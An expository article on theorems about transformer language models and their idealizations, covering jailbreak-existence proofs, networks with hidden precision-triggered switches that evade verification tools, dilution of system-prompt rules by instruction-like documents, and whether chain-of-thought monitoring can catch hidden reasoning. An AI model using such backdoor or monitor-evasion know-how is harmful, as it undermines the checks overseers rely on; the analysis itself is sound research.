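# What idealized assumptions in language model theory hide about real safety behaviour

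## What do theorems about language models assume?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every fragment that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all run on such programs. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists and statisticians have proved theorems about which functions the underlying network can compute, what training on finite data will produce, and whether some input can always defeat safety training. Writers on AI safety cite these theorems as evidence that a danger is unavoidable or that a protection works.

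Theorems about language models concern simplified versions of those models. An idealization is an assumption that makes a proof possible but is false, or only roughly true, of the deployed system. Such assumptions are normal in science and often harmless. A theorem transfers when its conclusion holds for the deployed system with usable numbers. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of every stage in a model's life, from data collection to evaluation, and calls it "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering.

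### From text to the next token

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the rest of this computation, the forward pass, in its standard form. The vectors go through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another. A feed-forward network then applies the same small calculation to each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vectors it received.

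For attention, the network multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. With $d$ standing for the number of entries in a key, the network then computes

$$s_{i,j}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{i,j}=\frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{i,m}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j .$$

The score $s_{i,j}$ measures how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The middle formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The resulting weighted average is $y_i$, which one more learned matrix then transforms. The sums stop at position $i$ because a model that generates text has no access to later tokens. An exponential is never zero, so softmax attention gives every visible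 token some weight. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token or tokens.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the forward pass again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, often after a rule such as top-k or top-p has removed unlikely candidates. In the mathematical description, this draw is the only source of chance. The prompt is the text from which generation starts, such as a developer's instructions followed by a user's question. Any intermediate steps the model writes before its answer form a chain of thought. The prompt and output together must fit into the context window, which has a fixed maximum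 length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

The learned numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. In pretraining, an optimization program goes through a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference training, which follows, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the optimizer adjusts the weights to increase a reward based on human preferences.

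### The parts of a theorem

A theorem about a language model consists of definitions of its terms, assumptions that limit the cases it covers, quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists", in a particular order), and a conclusion. People who cite a theorem tend to repeat only the conclusion. The quantifiers deserve at least as much care, because changing their order changes the claim. If every lock has a key that opens it, it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock.

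In *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved universality, the standard result that suitable weights exist. For any continuous function that turns a sequence of vectors from a bounded region into another sequence of the same fixed length, and any error tolerance above zero, some transformer approximates the function to within that tolerance, even with only two attention heads per layer. The weights depend on the function, so a different function may need a different network. The error is averaged over the region, so it can still be large on a small part of the region. In the proof, Yun and colleagues construct the weights by hand, without training.

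*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts the quantifiers in a different order. It proves that there is one finite transformer such that every computable function has a prompt that makes the transformer compute it correctly on every input, by writing a chain of thought. The weights stay fixed, and the prompt encodes a small program that the transformer executes step by step. Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer for the proof, with hard attention and exact arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't establish whether any commercial chatbot has the same property.

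*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) also proves a safety result of the form "there exists a prompt", but it starts from a given model. It assumes that the model's output distribution is a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight above zero, and a well-behaved part, and that the two parts differ enough to be distinguished by the text they produce. Then, however small the bad part's weight, some prompt brings the model's average behaviour arbitrarily close to that of the bad part.

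A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for a given model on every input in a specified set. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual example from image classification and similar tasks: every input within a small distance of a chosen input receives the same label as that input. One counterexample refutes such a claim, and the claim does not cover inputs outside the stated distance.

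The three forms establish different things about the same safety question, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Some setting of a transformer's weights may make it refuse all of them, even if training never finds that setting. A given model may comply with a harmful request under some prompt, even if no attacker ever finds that prompt. A proof that a given model refuses every harmful prompt of up to 1,000 tokens would rule out all attacks within that limit.

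### The common idealizations

Six assumptions recur in the literature.

| Idealization | What it buys the prover | What deployed systems have |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attention | Attention becomes a discrete choice, open to tools from logic and automata theory | Softmax attention, with some weight on every visible token |
| Unlimited precision | One number can hold any amount of information, and rounding never spoils a step | Numbers with a fixed count of bits |
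| Infinite data | Errors from having seen too few examples shrink to zero | A finite, uneven collection of text |
| Perfect optimization | The best possible weights stand in for the outcome of training | A training run that stops wherever it has got to |
| Unbounded prompts | Small effects of single tokens can add up without limit | A fixed context window |
| A perfect definition of harm | A disputed judgement becomes a function that fits into a formula | Raters, classifiers and written policies that disagree |

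The assumption about precision can by itself change what a transformer can compute. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, built a softmax transformer over the real numbers that solves a problem no computer program can solve. It accepts a string of 0s and 1s exactly when the fraction of 1s is below Chaitin's constant, the probability that a certain universal computer eventually halts. No program can compute the digits of this constant, but a real-valued network can have it built in. Dooley and colleagues also proved that, even with unlimited precision, such a transformer cannot read out the $k$-th bit of a number in its input once $k$ grows faster than the fourth power of the input length.

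The theorems make assumptions about how data is sampled as well as how much there is. Classical learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but Gan and colleagues point out that web-scale text, which mixes many sources, does not fit this description.

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a 2024 survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, explains that any maximum length would make every set of strings finite and erase most of the distinctions the theory exists to draw. Assuming unbounded length can also lead to correct predictions about real systems, even though it is false of them, and some of the predicted limits appear on short strings. There are theoretical reasons to expect transformers to have trouble with PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and in experiments they failed to learn it on strings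 of only 2 to 50 symbols.

### Four questions to put to a theorem

1. Which machine is it about?
2. Does the proof show that the object exists, or that training produces it?
3. Which inputs, lengths and costs does it cover?
4. Which property does it guarantee, and is that the harm people care about?

Whether a softmax transformer can handle PARITY depends on details of the model that most summaries would leave out. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that softmax transformers cannot generate PARITY. Two years later, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed softmax transformers that recognize it. Strobl and colleagues trace the conflict to different assumptions. Hahn required every step of the network to respond smoothly to its input, and required the predictions to approach perfection on long strings. One of Chiang and Cholak's constructions is smooth, but its correct answers are not confident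 enough to meet Hahn's standard. The other can be made as confident as desired, but it sets to zero a small constant in layer normalization, a rescaling step inside each layer. Every implementation known to Strobl and colleagues keeps that constant above zero.

Theorists distinguish expressivity, which concerns the functions that some setting of the weights could compute, from learnability, which concerns the functions that training on finite data actually finds. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with the behaviour of trained models and found that predictions of difficulty were much more reliable than predictions of ease. The paper attributes this to the fact that a prediction of ease usually rests on a handcrafted construction, which training is not guaranteed to find. It also warns that a theory may correctly predict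 a failure but explain it wrongly. The small transformers in the study could not fit even the training data for PARITY, which suggests an obstacle in optimization, although several theories had predicted the failure on grounds of expressivity.

The model size that a proof requires often appears in a lemma rather than in the main theorem. A key step in the proof by Yun and colleagues lays a grid over the space of inputs and uses a number of attention layers that grows exponentially with the length of each token's vector. With a grid spacing of one tenth and vectors of ten entries, the construction needs about ten billion layers. Real models have far longer vectors and far fewer layers. Theorems also differ in which inputs they cover. A worst-case claim concerns every allowed input, including ones that nobody will ever type, while an average-case claim concerns inputs drawn from a stated distribution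 and can fail when users' inputs don't follow it.

Theorems can also define a property differently from its everyday meaning. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) assume a ground-truth function that assigns each input string a single correct output. A model hallucinates, in their sense, if at every stage of its training its output differs from that function's on at least one of infinitely many strings. A true answer in different words counts as a mismatch. Users who complain of hallucination usually mean plausible falsehoods in answers they rely on. Wolf and colleagues similarly assume that every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for each kind of behaviour. Nobody has such a scoring function, and scoring sentences one at a time could miss harm that emerges only from several innocent-looking sentences together.

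### Misleading in both directions

A safety proof about an idealized network may not hold for the deployed one. The certificates that Szász and colleagues examined are proofs about a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so the order of operations matters. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, which adds randomness to a forward pass that the textbook description treats as deterministic. Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the order or precision of the arithmetic. These networks behave well in real-number arithmetic but can be made to misbehave arbitrarily when deployed, and all the verification tools they tested were vulnerable. The attack requires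 a malicious designer who knows the deployment environment. It shows that a certificate alone cannot rule out large deviations in the deployed network, but not that ordinary networks have them.

Conversely, a theorem can prove that failures are inevitable even if they are rare in practice. Xu and colleagues proved that for every computable language model there is a computable ground truth on which the model hallucinates. Because a single error might be negligible, they strengthened the result to infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replied that an infinite set can still have a tiny probability. For example, if someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, infinitely many of the possible outcomes begin with thirty tails, but the chance of seeing any of them is about one in a billion. Suzuki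 and colleagues also proved that, for any ground truth and any distribution of inputs, enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns how many inputs cause hallucinations, regardless of how often those inputs occur.

The reassuring theorem also relies on an idealization. The learner in its proof is a rote memorizer that stores every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty string for anything new. The amount of data needed for the proof's guarantee therefore grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For an alphabet of 27 symbols and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula requires more than $10^{30}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is huge and that no method can avoid it under such weak assumptions. They do not suggest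 that practical models need so much data, since real language has structure that the proof ignores. They set out to show that infinitely many errors need not be a practical problem, and their argument succeeds. Neither theorem can be used to work out how often a particular chatbot errs on the questions people ask it.

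## What can a transformer compute when attention and arithmetic are imperfect?

Most claims that a transformer can compute anything rest on two theorems from 2019. Both concern expressivity. One relies on the network being as deep as necessary, and the other on its numbers having as many digits as necessary.

### Unlimited depth and unlimited precision

Yun and colleagues prove their universality theorem with a narrow, deep network. Each attention head's queries and keys are single numbers, and each feed-forward network has four hidden units, whatever the function or the sequence length. Feed-forward layers first round each input to a point on the proof's grid. Attention layers then give each position a code number unique to that position in that rounded sequence. Further feed-forward layers convert each code number into the required output, so the finished network is a very large lookup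 table.

The ten billion attention layers in the earlier example are only a small part of this table. With grid spacing $\delta$, vectors of $d$ entries and $n$ tokens, the whole construction needs on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers, which is about $10^{101}$ for ten tokens in that example. Yun and colleagues show that this kind of growth is unavoidable in the worst case if the function is only known to be continuous. The theorem also sets no limit on precision. In the same example, the code numbers must take more than $10^{90}$ different values, which requires about 300 bits per number, while deployed models typically use 16 or fewer. Yun and colleagues doubt that practical transformers, with their fixed depth, can produce such codes exactly.

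The other theorem concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine is a control unit with finitely many states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that for every Turing machine, there is a transformer that reproduces its whole computation. The transformer is small, with one layer that processes the input and three that produce output vectors one at a time. For a machine with ten states and four symbols, its vectors have only 47 entries.

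Each output vector records the machine's state and the symbol under its read-write head at one moment. To produce the next vector, a feed-forward network applies the machine's transition rule. An attention layer then computes the head's new cell from all its past movements. Another attention layer retrieves the symbol that the machine wrote on its last visit to that cell. The retrieval has to pick out one moment among arbitrarily many, so Pérez and colleagues assume hard attention and position numbers of arbitrary precision. They also let the transformer feed its outputs back in for as long as the simulated machine runs.

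Pérez and colleagues show that their result fails at fixed precision. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position vectors, so adding them to the tokens just enlarges the alphabet. Whatever the alphabet, their network without position information gives the same output for any two strings that contain each symbol in the same proportion. It cannot distinguish ab from aabb, so it cannot decide whether a string contains an even number of a's.

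### One forward pass under three sets of assumptions

Between these extremes, theorists ask which yes-or-no questions about strings a transformer can answer correctly at every length in a single forward pass. The answer depends on the kind of attention and the number format. "Log-precision" in the table means the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, an assumption Kolaitis and Sengupta describe as common.

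| Question about a string | Masked hard attention | Fixed-precision softmax | Log-precision softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it begin with b? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it ab repeated, as in ababab? | Yes | No | Not ruled out |
| Is the number of b's even? | No | No | Not ruled out |
| Is it a run of a's, then an equally long run of b's? | No | No | Yes |

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, studied transformers that have no position encodings and in which each position attends to exactly one earlier position. They proved that these transformers can recognize every star-free language and no others. A star-free language is a set of strings that one can describe with single symbols, "or", "not" and concatenation, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free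 language because a list of prohibitions describes them: they never begin with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The set of strings with an even number of b's is not star-free.

Suppose an AI agent may act only if the latest command in its log is "resume" rather than "stop". This rule is star-free, so a hard-attention transformer can follow it on logs of any length. One head attends to the most recent command and copies it.

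Softmax attention at fixed precision cannot follow the same stop-and-resume rule under otherwise similar conditions. This follows from a theorem in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025), which shows that such transformers are exactly as expressive as a small temporal logic. This logic is a language for statements about order, and its only time operator means "at some earlier position". Its formulas can require that a "stop" occurred earlier, or that a "resume" came after some "stop", but they cannot require that no "stop" came after the last "resume". Equivalently, these transformers can imitate only finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left, and the rule needs a machine that moves back and forth between states. Without position encodings, softmax gives equal weight to all earlier commands with the same score, so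 a head cannot single out the latest.

Deployed models do have position encodings. Li and Cotterell show that an encoding adds statements about positions to the logic, but they don't determine which statements the common encodings add. They also assume that no token attends to itself, whereas in most deployed models every token does. Letting tokens attend to themselves makes the network weaker. Without position encodings, such a network cannot recognize strings that begin with bb, because the first two positions of these strings carry identical vectors. The theorem's result about the stop-and-resume rule therefore doesn't transfer to a chatbot without a further argument about that chatbot's position encoding.

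Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied transformers with softmax attention and log precision, meaning that the number of bits used to store each value grows with the logarithm of the input length. The base-2 logarithm is about 11 for 2,000 tokens and about 20 for a million, so there are always enough bits to point to any position. They proved that every yes-or-no function such a transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0. Problems in this class can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. As the input grows, the circuits' depth stays fixed and their size grows only polynomially. These circuits can simulate the transformer because it has a fixed number of layers, and a few levels of threshold gates can do the arithmetic inside each one.

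TC0 is an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so they may not be able to solve every problem in the class. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) tightened the bound to first-order logic with majority votes, whose formulas can include conditions on "at least half of the positions". As a consequence, the transformer's yes-or-no answer equals a single bit of the quotient of two integers, which simple formulas define from the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (David Chiang, 2024) extended the TC0 bound to levels of precision far beyond practical use, so adding bits within any practical range will not take a single forward pass out of the class.

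A deployed model has a fixed number format and a fixed maximum length, so neither the log-precision nor the fixed-precision theorem describes it exactly. At fixed precision, very small attention weights round to zero, so a head can give weight to only a limited number of tokens. By the formula in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper, uniform attention can cover about 2,000 tokens in an 8-bit format, about 67 million in the usual 16-bit format, and more than $10^{40}$ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range that is common in AI. By this measure, a bfloat16 model with a million-token context is closer to the log-precision idealization than to the fixed-precision one.

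The fixed-precision theory nevertheless made accurate predictions at short lengths. Li and Cotterell trained small transformers with 32-bit numbers and tested them on strings of at most 500 symbols, and the models failed on every tested language outside the predicted class. The proof relies on a limit on how many tokens can receive nonzero attention weight. That limit cannot have caused these failures, because no weight needs to round to zero at this precision and length.

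### Dilution and sharpening

Softmax attention has a difficulty with long inputs even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose one token in a context of $n$ tokens matters, and its score exceeds the score of each of the $n-1$ others by a gap $g$. The softmax formula gives it the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}.$$

For a gap of $g=10$, $e^g$ is about 22,000. The token's weight is then 0.96 when $n$ is 1,000, 0.18 when $n$ is 100,000 and 0.02 when $n$ is a million. The rest of the average comes from the irrelevant tokens. To keep the weight constant, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the context length. For a weight of 0.96, the gap must be 10 at a thousand tokens and 16.9 at a million.

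*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general version of this effect, which Michael Hahn proved in 2020. If a softmax transformer has fixed weights, bounded position encodings, and feed-forward and other per-token steps that respond smoothly to their inputs, changing one earlier token changes the final output by at most a constant divided by $n$. The constant can be enormous. In the example above, the weight behaves like $22{,}000/n$ once $n$ is large, so the bound doesn't meaningfully limit the change until the context reaches tens of thousands of tokens. A network with several layers can have a much larger constant. Under hard attention, by contrast, one token can change the output by a fixed amount at any length.

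A softmax transformer that imitates hard attention and keeps a fixed margin between "yes" and "no" must therefore break one of Hahn's conditions. One way is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with $n$, which sharpens attention. For the stop-and-resume rule, Yang, Strobl and colleagues' construction amounts to adding $6n$ points to every command's score, and 3 points to every token's score for each place from the start. The latest command then beats each earlier command by at least 3 points and every other token by more than $3n$. The softmax result is within 0.2 of the hard-attention result, and a feed-forward network rounds it to exactly 0 or 1.

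This works in exact arithmetic. But at 100,000 tokens the bonus for a command is 600,000, and bfloat16 numbers of that size are 4,096 apart, so rounding erases the 3-point differences that identify the latest command. Yang, Strobl and colleagues also show how to convert any transformer that averages over its top-scoring positions to softmax attention. The attention must be sharper when the gap between the best and next-best scores is smaller, and in published constructions that gap usually shrinks as a power of the context length.

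Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid shrinking gaps between attention scores by making the network bigger. They write positions in binary across many entries of a vector, so that every activation in the underlying hard-attention design is −1, 0 or 1. Any two unequal scores are then at least $1/\sqrt{d}$ apart, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. If the best score leads the next best by $\beta$, the softmax weights differ from the hard-attention weights by at most $2ne^{-\beta}$ in total, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For a million tokens and a total error of 0.01, $\beta$ has to be about 19. With 64-entry keys, multiplying the queries and keys by about 12 each gives this lead. An extra feed-forward step after each attention layer corrects the remaining error by moving any value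 within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to that number.

The network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest context it has to handle, so no single network handles all lengths. Deployed models have a maximum length anyway. When sized this way and allowed to write out intermediate steps as text, Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers simulate Turing machines, as those of Pérez and colleagues do. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. The paper removes two of the least realistic assumptions in the older theorem, hard attention and high precision, though its weights are still designed rather than trained.

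The choice of idealization also changes the practical advice. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search step by step. Six-layer models failed on the longest searches. The older log-precision theory suggests that higher numerical precision would help, while the new theory suggests using a larger model. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem.

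### What a trained network can do about dilution

The formula for $\alpha$ describes one head in one layer with a fixed gap, but a trained model can avoid this limit in several ways. The optimizer can enlarge the gap, since doubling both queries and keys quadruples every score. Engineers can also sharpen attention by multiplying scores by the logarithm of the context length. Yang, Strobl and colleagues cite two experiments in which this method improved length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in training.

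Later layers can correct an earlier layer's errors. In Li and Cotterell's proof, for example, an attention head has to detect whether a symbol has occurred before. When the symbol has occurred too often, the weight on each occurrence rounds to zero, and the head's output wrongly indicates that there were none. The network therefore marks the occurrences at which this head still worked. There are only a limited number of these, so a head in the next layer can attend to them without their weights rounding to zero. A feed-forward network then combines the outputs of the two heads.

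An instruction's content can also spread to nearby tokens, and later tokens can retrieve it from these copies as well as from the original. With 100 copies in a million tokens and a gap of 10, the copies together receive 69% of the attention weight, compared with 2% for a single token.

Layer normalization can enlarge a faint signal, so even an attention weight of 0.02 leaves a usable trace if the values of the irrelevant tokens cancel out. Otherwise, normalization enlarges the noise along with the signal. The amplification is also limited, because implementations divide by the square root of the variance plus a small constant. With a constant of $10^{-5}$, normalization can magnify a small difference by a factor of at most about 316, before any learned scaling.

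### Does dilution weaken safety rules?

Developers usually put a model's standing rules in a system prompt, a block of text at the start of the context. An agent may then read hundreds of thousands of tokens of documents, code and tool output. If dilution affected the rules as it affects the single token in the example, the rules would lose nearly all their influence.

The arithmetic supports this fear only under narrow conditions. A system prompt has many tokens. If it has 500 and each scores 10 points above the filler, together they keep 92% of the weight in a context of a million tokens. Text that resembles the rules is a greater threat than filler. If 50,000 tokens of a retrieved document look enough like instructions to score as high as the system prompt, the system prompt gets at most 1% of the weight, however far both score above the filler. Sharpening cannot help, because it raises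 the scores of the document and the system prompt equally.

None of the theoretical papers above measures whether a model still follows its system prompt, or whether its safeguards hold, as the context grows. They show that dilution can happen in a softmax head, but not whether it explains any particular lapse in safety behaviour. If a model broke more rules in longer contexts, that would fit the dilution account, but it would fit several others equally well. Training may have included few long conversations with rules at the start, the position encoding may work badly at distances that were rare in training, or the later text may contain requests that conflict with the rules.

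An experiment could separate these explanations by intervening on attention. Researchers would vary the amount of neutral filler while holding the rules and the final request fixed, and record the model's compliance and the attention weight on the rules. If dilution is the cause, raising the scores of the rule tokens by the logarithm of the added length should restore compliance without retraining. Repeating the rules near the end of the context would be a weaker test, because it also puts them closer to the request. The Sudoku experiment shows the value of changing one suspected cause at a time, but it doesn't isolate dilution either, because extra layers could help in many ways.

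Until such an experiment links the two, dilution is a reason to test a model at its full context length, but it doesn't prove that the rules will fail there. Finding sharp attention patterns doesn't prove that the rules will hold, either.

### Conjectures under the theorems

Some of the limits in this field also depend on unproved statements about computation. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. It contains TC0, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but no one has proved this. One problem in NC1 is evaluating a nested true-or-false formula. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no log-precision transformer can do this for formulas of every size in one forward pass, but if the two classes are equal, the TC0 bound doesn't rule it out.

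Some limits rest on weaker assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper lists problems, including solving systems of linear equations, that log-precision transformers cannot solve exactly on all large inputs if TC0 differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This is a weaker assumption than TC0 differing from NC1, because P contains NC1. Their 2023 paper proves without any conjecture that these transformers cannot compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant, of a matrix of 0s and 1s. The exact results for hard attention and for fixed-precision softmax don't rest on conjectures either.

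Unconditional limits on more realistic transformers are hard to prove. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proving limits on transformers without masking would also prove new limits on a type of constant-depth circuit that current proof techniques cannot handle. For now, many impossibility claims about a single forward pass depend on the unproven assumption that two complexity classes differ. Merrill and Sabharwal add that such claims concern exact solutions on large enough inputs, so a transformer may still solve every instance its users submit.

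The risk of relying on a conjecture became concrete in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, reports that OpenAI released a proof, with a version in the proof checker Lean, that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and its strong version (SETH) are both false. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each mention three variables. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cm}$ for $m$ variables, with some fixed $c>0$. SETH held that as the conditions grow longer, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all $2^m$ choices. The new algorithm takes roughly $2^{O(m\log\log m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ time for conditions of any fixed length.

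SETH had mattered for claims about how much computation attention requires. A standard implementation computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the context length. Proofs that no algorithm can do substantially better often assumed SETH. They showed that a much faster way to compute attention would give a much faster way to solve SAT, which would be impossible if SETH were true.

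A fast SAT algorithm now exists, but that doesn't imply fast algorithms for the problems that were proved hard by assuming SAT is hard. Many of those proofs go through the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether a collection of vectors of 0s and 1s contains two that never have a 1 in the same place. To translate a SAT problem into this form, we split its $m$ variables into two halves. For each of the $2^{m/2}$ settings of a half, we write a vector with one entry per condition, which is 0 if the setting satisfies the condition and 1 if it does not. A setting of the left half and a setting of the right half together satisfy every condition exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same place. An algorithm that handled $n$ vectors in time $n^{1.8}$ would therefore solve SAT in time about $2^{0.9m}$. A fast SAT algorithm gives no method for an arbitrary collection of vectors,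 because the translation goes only from SAT to vectors.

Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{2-\epsilon}$, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, once the length of the vectors grows faster than $\log n$. In his post of October 28, 2026, Fortnow lists the conjecture among the consequences of SETH, reports no algorithm that violates it, and points out that the failure of SETH doesn't make its consequences false. The refutation of SETH removed one reason to believe the conjecture but left it open. A lower bound on attention that used SETH only to reach orthogonal vectors can assume this conjecture instead, but a bound that used SETH in some other way needs a new premise or a new proof. The refutation itself has not produced a faster way to compute attention.

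## Does limited depth force a model to write its reasoning down?

AI developers read chains of thought for signs that a model is planning something harmful. One argument for relying on them is that a transformer has limited depth. In a single forward pass, it can carry out only so many serial steps, each needing the result of the one before. Information can return from the last layer to the first only through the token the model writes, so long reasoning must pass through text, which people can read. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

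The argument depends on three claims: that the model needs intermediate tokens, that people can read them, and that they reflect the model's real reasons. The theorems support only the first claim, and only for tasks that are hard enough.

### What extra steps buy

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems it can solve with $t(n)$ written steps on inputs of length $n$, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ those that a Turing machine can solve in time proportional to $t(n)$. Then

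$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored.

The proof of the left-hand side adapts the simulation by Pérez and colleagues, in which the model writes one token per machine step, but needs no extra position encodings. Attention computes the numbers of tape cells as averages, so the same cell $x$ is represented by a different value, $x/i$, at each position $i$. Layer normalization removes this difference because rescaling the vector $(x/i,\,1/i,\,-x/i,\,-1/i)$ to length one gives the same result for every $i$. The construction needs hard attention that averages over tied positions and a slightly generalized form of layer normalization.

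| Written steps on an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a short chain adds so little. A chain of $T$ binary tokens has $2^T$ possible versions, about a million for 20 tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. If $T$ grows only like $\log n$, the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant in depth.

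They also proved that $T$ steps are enough to simulate any circuit with $T$ gates, even at fixed precision. Each token is the output of one gate. The position encoding specifies the next gate and its two inputs, attention fetches those inputs, and a feed-forward network computes the result. Since the position encoding contains the whole circuit, every input length needs its own model.

The range of problems a model can solve keeps growing as it is allowed to write more reasoning steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable $r(n)\ge n$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some problem is solvable with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps but not with a constant multiple of $r(n)$. Known simulations already imply that some problems are solvable with $t^9$ steps but not with $t$. If a small increase in steps added nothing, padding the inputs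 with dummy symbols would show that the next small increase added nothing either, and repeating this argument would eventually contradict the known gap between $t$ and $t^9$. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it doesn't identify a practical task that requires the extra steps.

### A worked example: shuffling cups

Suppose five cups, ABCDE, stand in a row, and a list of $n$ instructions rearranges them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "move the last cup to the front" then gives EBACD. The same two instructions in the opposite order give AEBCD, so counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough to find the final arrangement. If a model writes down the arrangement after every instruction, it can find the next one by looking up the previous arrangement and the next instruction in a table of 120 by 120 entries.

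A model that writes nothing down can still combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, in parallel, then combine the results the same way until one is left. For $n$ instructions this takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds (7 for 128 instructions, 10 for 1,024), but the number of layers is fixed. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, so if NC1 is larger than TC0, no log-precision transformer solves it at every length in one pass. In Li and colleagues' experiments, shallow transformers without a chain usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Training them with the intermediate arrangements as extra labels did not close the gap to models that could write the arrangements down.

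In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask what a model can do after someone deletes its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach. If someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, a transformer's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however the transformer was trained. They tested this on the 60 rearrangements of five items that can be made with an even number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the ceiling for working out the result of a long list of these rearrangements is barely above guessing.

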